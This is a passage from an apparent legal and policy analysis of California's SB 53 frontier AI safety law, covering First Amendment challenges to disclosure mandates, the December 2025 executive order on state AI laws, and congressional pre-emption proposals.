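| *Central Hudson* (1980), or intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The duty directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
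| Strict scrutiny | Non-commercial speech | The duty is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

Commercial speech, defined narrowly, is speech that only proposes a sale. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, also counts some speech about an actual or possible transaction, such as a product warning. Its recent cases mostly depend on how far this broader definition extends.

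### What the courts have decided

California's AB 587 required social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. X Corp., the owner of the social network X, sued, and on 4 September 2024 the Ninth Circuit held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that the reporting requirement probably violated the First Amendment.

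The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* (2024) reproduces the main reasoning. A company's existing moderation policy might be commercial speech, but its opinions about the policy and its reasons for it were "different in character and kind". A company that reported whether it treated posts about election fraud as misinformation would be taking a position on a political dispute.

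California replied that it only wanted transparency. The judges answered that a transparency law still faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech. They pointed out that a duty to publish the political affiliations of a platform's managers would not become a commercial disclosure just because some users might choose a platform on that basis. California settled the case in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce these provisions.

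Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has had less success against AB 2013, California's law requiring summaries of training data. In early March 2026 Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge, refused to block it. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). For example, a buyer might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. He applied the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but found that xAI had not shown it probably would.

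xAI also argued that California was taking its trade secrets without compensation. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that Judge Bernal found the claim too general, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that they had not published a decision by 28 November. Judge Bernal's ruling is therefore the latest known.

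#### The climate decision

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* on 9 November 2026 is the most useful guide to SB 53 because the court allowed some disclosures and blocked others. The case concerned two California laws on companies that do business in the state. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to report their climate-related financial risks.

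The Ninth Circuit majority let California require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority's comparison of these reports to "product warnings in capital markets". Companies did not have to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The majority also credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under such mandatory reporting.

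The court held that California probably could not require a company to report emissions by its suppliers and customers. Such reports concern other people's conduct, and the company would often have to rely on estimates.

SB 261's climate-risk reporting requirement failed too. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court distinguished factual reports of past emissions from predictions about legislation, lawsuits and reputational damage. The court also objected that companies would have to make value judgements about how climate change should influence their strategy.

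One of the three judges, Mark Bennett, would have blocked all of SB 253. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports his view that emissions data do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. The climate, social media and training-data rulings all came before trial and decided only who was likely to win. The full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court could still change the rules.

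### How SB 53's duties compare

Nobody appears to have challenged SB 53 in court by early December 2026. Some of its duties would be easier to defend than others.

The confidential incident reports look safest from a First Amendment challenge because they consist mostly of factual information about the developer's own operations, such as the date of an incident. In *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report price information to a state agency. The court treated those reports as commercial speech and held that the law survived intermediate scrutiny.

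A challenger could argue that a confidential report is not commercial speech because it cannot inform customers or investors. But confidentiality also means that the developer does not have to take part in a public debate, and California wants the reports for public safety, a weightier interest than informing consumers. The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use are more vulnerable to challenge because they may contain predictions as well as facts.

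The release date, supported languages and intended uses in a transparency report are ordinary product facts, much like AB 2013's summaries. The risk summaries that large developers must add are harder to classify. A summary might report that a model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks, which is a fact about a past test, and also that the model is unlikely to help someone build a biological weapon, which is a prediction. A challenger could compare that prediction with the climate-risk reports and, because it partly concerns what strangers would do with the model, with the reports on suppliers' emissions. California could reply that SB 53 asks only for a summary of an assessment the developer has already made, based on tests of its own product.

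The framework is the most vulnerable of the three. Setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities requires a view about uncertain future harms. The duty to justify material changes is the part of SB 53 most like the explanation of reasons in *X Corp.* A court could strike down that duty alone, because SB 53 has a severability clause that would keep the others in force.

California's best defence of the framework requirement is that a framework is a plan for the developer's own conduct. The state has long required employers to write and carry out workplace-safety programmes, and nobody would normally call those political speech. SB 53 does not require a developer to agree that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, so a developer could say that it thinks the danger is small and then describe its tests. The comparison with workplace safety is imperfect, however, because employers do not have to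 publish their programmes.

A challenger would do best to rely on the ruling on SB 261. Because experts disagree about how likely AI catastrophes are, and the question has become political, the challenger could argue that California is making companies answer a speculative question, in a format the state chose, for an audience that mostly isn't buying anything. The state could answer that the probability of a cyberattack or a weapons accident is a technical question, even if politicians argue about it. Investors and business customers also have commercial reasons to care whether a model might carry out an attack.

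In the climate case, California could cite studies showing that mandatory reports reduced emissions, but no comparable study shows that publishing safety frameworks reduces catastrophic risk. If a court applied strict scrutiny, preventing mass casualties would surely count as a compelling interest, but California would find it harder to show that voluntary disclosure could not achieve that goal. The research by Wang and colleagues on companies' promises to the White House would help, because it found that outsiders often could not tell whether companies had kept those promises.

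Under current court decisions, the requirements for incident reports and for the factual parts of the transparency reports would probably survive a legal challenge. The framework requirement probably would too, but that is much less certain.

SB 53 also bans false and misleading statements. States may punish misleading commercial speech, and in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) the California Supreme Court treated a company's public defence of its factories' working conditions as commercial speech. A developer's claim about its safeguards seems similar. The state would find it much harder to punish an executive's opinion in a policy debate about the future of AI.

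The lack of a lawsuit is weak evidence that SB 53 is constitutional, because a developer can wait until the Attorney General seeks a penalty and then raise the First Amendment as a defence. A successful challenge might also lead to a law that most developers would like less. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit suggested that California could regulate emissions directly instead of making companies talk about them. If a court said the same about AI, the obvious replacement for SB 53 would be a law requiring particular safeguards.

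### The December 2025 executive order

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order on a national policy framework for AI. An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot annul a state statute. Under the Constitution, that takes an act of Congress, a treaty or a valid regulation that Congress has authorised. The order therefore works indirectly:

- The Justice Department was to create a task force to sue over state AI laws.
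- The Commerce Department was to identify onerous state laws, including any whose disclosure duties might violate the First Amendment, and withhold some broadband funding from states that have them.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.
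- White House advisers were to draft legislation for Congress.

The instructions on disclosure could clearly apply to SB 53. But a federal reporting standard would override the state law only if the Federal Communications Commission had authority over AI models, and Congress created that agency to regulate communications.

The Justice Department announced its task force on 9 January 2026. According to an internal memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force could argue that a state law is illegal, that existing federal regulations override it, or that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* notes that creating the task force did not in itself change any developer's obligations under state law.

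The Commerce Clause argument against SB 53 looks weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on the sale of pork, although most of the farms it affected were in other states. Like that law, SB 53 treats Californian developers no better than those elsewhere.

xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over a law against algorithmic discrimination, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The Justice Department intervened later that month. It objected that Colorado made companies guard against unintended discrimination but allowed some discrimination to promote diversity, according to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*. SB 53 contains no such provisions, so xAI's own arguments about compelled speech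 and interstate commerce would be easier to reuse against California.

The order puts part of the $42.5 billion federal broadband programme at risk, and that threat could matter more to some states than the lawsuits. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order. By June the administration's campaign against state laws had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

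### Pre-emption bills in Congress

Congress could pre-empt state AI laws, which the order cannot do, but its attempts have so far failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a narrower proposal on 4 June 2026, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would stop states from regulating how developers build AI models, but not how people use them. The ban would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. In exchange, large frontier developers would publish frameworks and undergo an independent audit every six months. Broadband Breakfast reports that penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft drew opposition from House Democrats within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections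 for Three Years* (2026).

Its sponsors then divided most of the package into eleven bills, which the House Science Committee approved in July. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The catastrophic-risk provisions went into the separate FRONTIER Act, which was before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the pieces could be combined into one bill for a floor vote in December. No pre-emption bill had become law by early December.

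Trahan's office told Saxena that the ban on state rules would reach AB 2013 and parts of SB 942, a California law on marking AI-generated content. The office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", which presumably means federal duties would replace them.

#### Whether general tort law would survive

According to Saxena, the June draft would leave in place generally applicable statutes on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. That account does not mention tort law. Negligence law is mainly judge-made, so a list of protected statutes might not cover it.

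Small differences in the wording of a federal pre-emption law could decide whether it blocks tort claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked negligence and strict liability claims. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it held that a ban on a state "law or regulation" about boat safety did not block a claim by the family of a woman killed by a propeller. Legislators who want to preserve tort claims should say so in the bill.

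The main claim in California's suit against OpenAI rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law, a consumer protection statute of general applicability that would probably survive pre-emption. The suit's public nuisance claim challenges how OpenAI tested unreleased models, and a developer could argue that this is an attempt to regulate how it builds them. If Congress displaced SB 53 but preserved general law, the state could no longer penalise a developer for breaking its framework, but injured people would keep their claims.

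### The patchwork argument

Supporters of pre-emption say that developers cannot reasonably comply with a different law in every state. Representative Erin Houchin, who backs the June draft, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause the United States to fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Complying with differing laws means paying lawyers, submitting duplicate filings and working out which rule is strictest.

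State frontier safety laws differ from one another less than state AI laws in general do. Colorado's rules on discrimination and California's on training data require quite different work. But California, New York and Illinois largely copied one another's duties to publish frameworks and report incidents, so a developer can meet most of them by writing one framework and reporting incidents within the shortest deadline. New York's filings and fees would add only a small cost for a large developer. Even the June draft defines catastrophic risk almost the same way as SB 53.

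The California and New York laws may not stay similar, because New York's new office can make its own rules and officials in different states may interpret the same words differently. But general tort law also varies from state to state, and carmakers still sell the same car in every state.

OpenAI has proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states first adopt matching rules that then become the basis for a national standard. This fits its request that California strengthen SB 53 and its later call for national requirements. OpenAI may therefore disagree with supporters of immediate pre-emption more about how to reach a national standard than about whether to have one.

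Thirty-six attorneys general have jointly told Congress that they oppose any broad pre-emption of state AI laws, according to Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* (2026). They have an institutional interest in keeping their authority, but some voters seem to agree with them. In a poll published by the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, 56% of voters in Obernolte's district opposed weakening California's laws on catastrophic AI risks.

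Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that states had served as a "backstop" while Congress stalled. The July attack on Hugging Face supports his point. It exposed a gap in SB 53's reporting duty that California can fix by amending the law, but that only Congress could fix during a three-year freeze.
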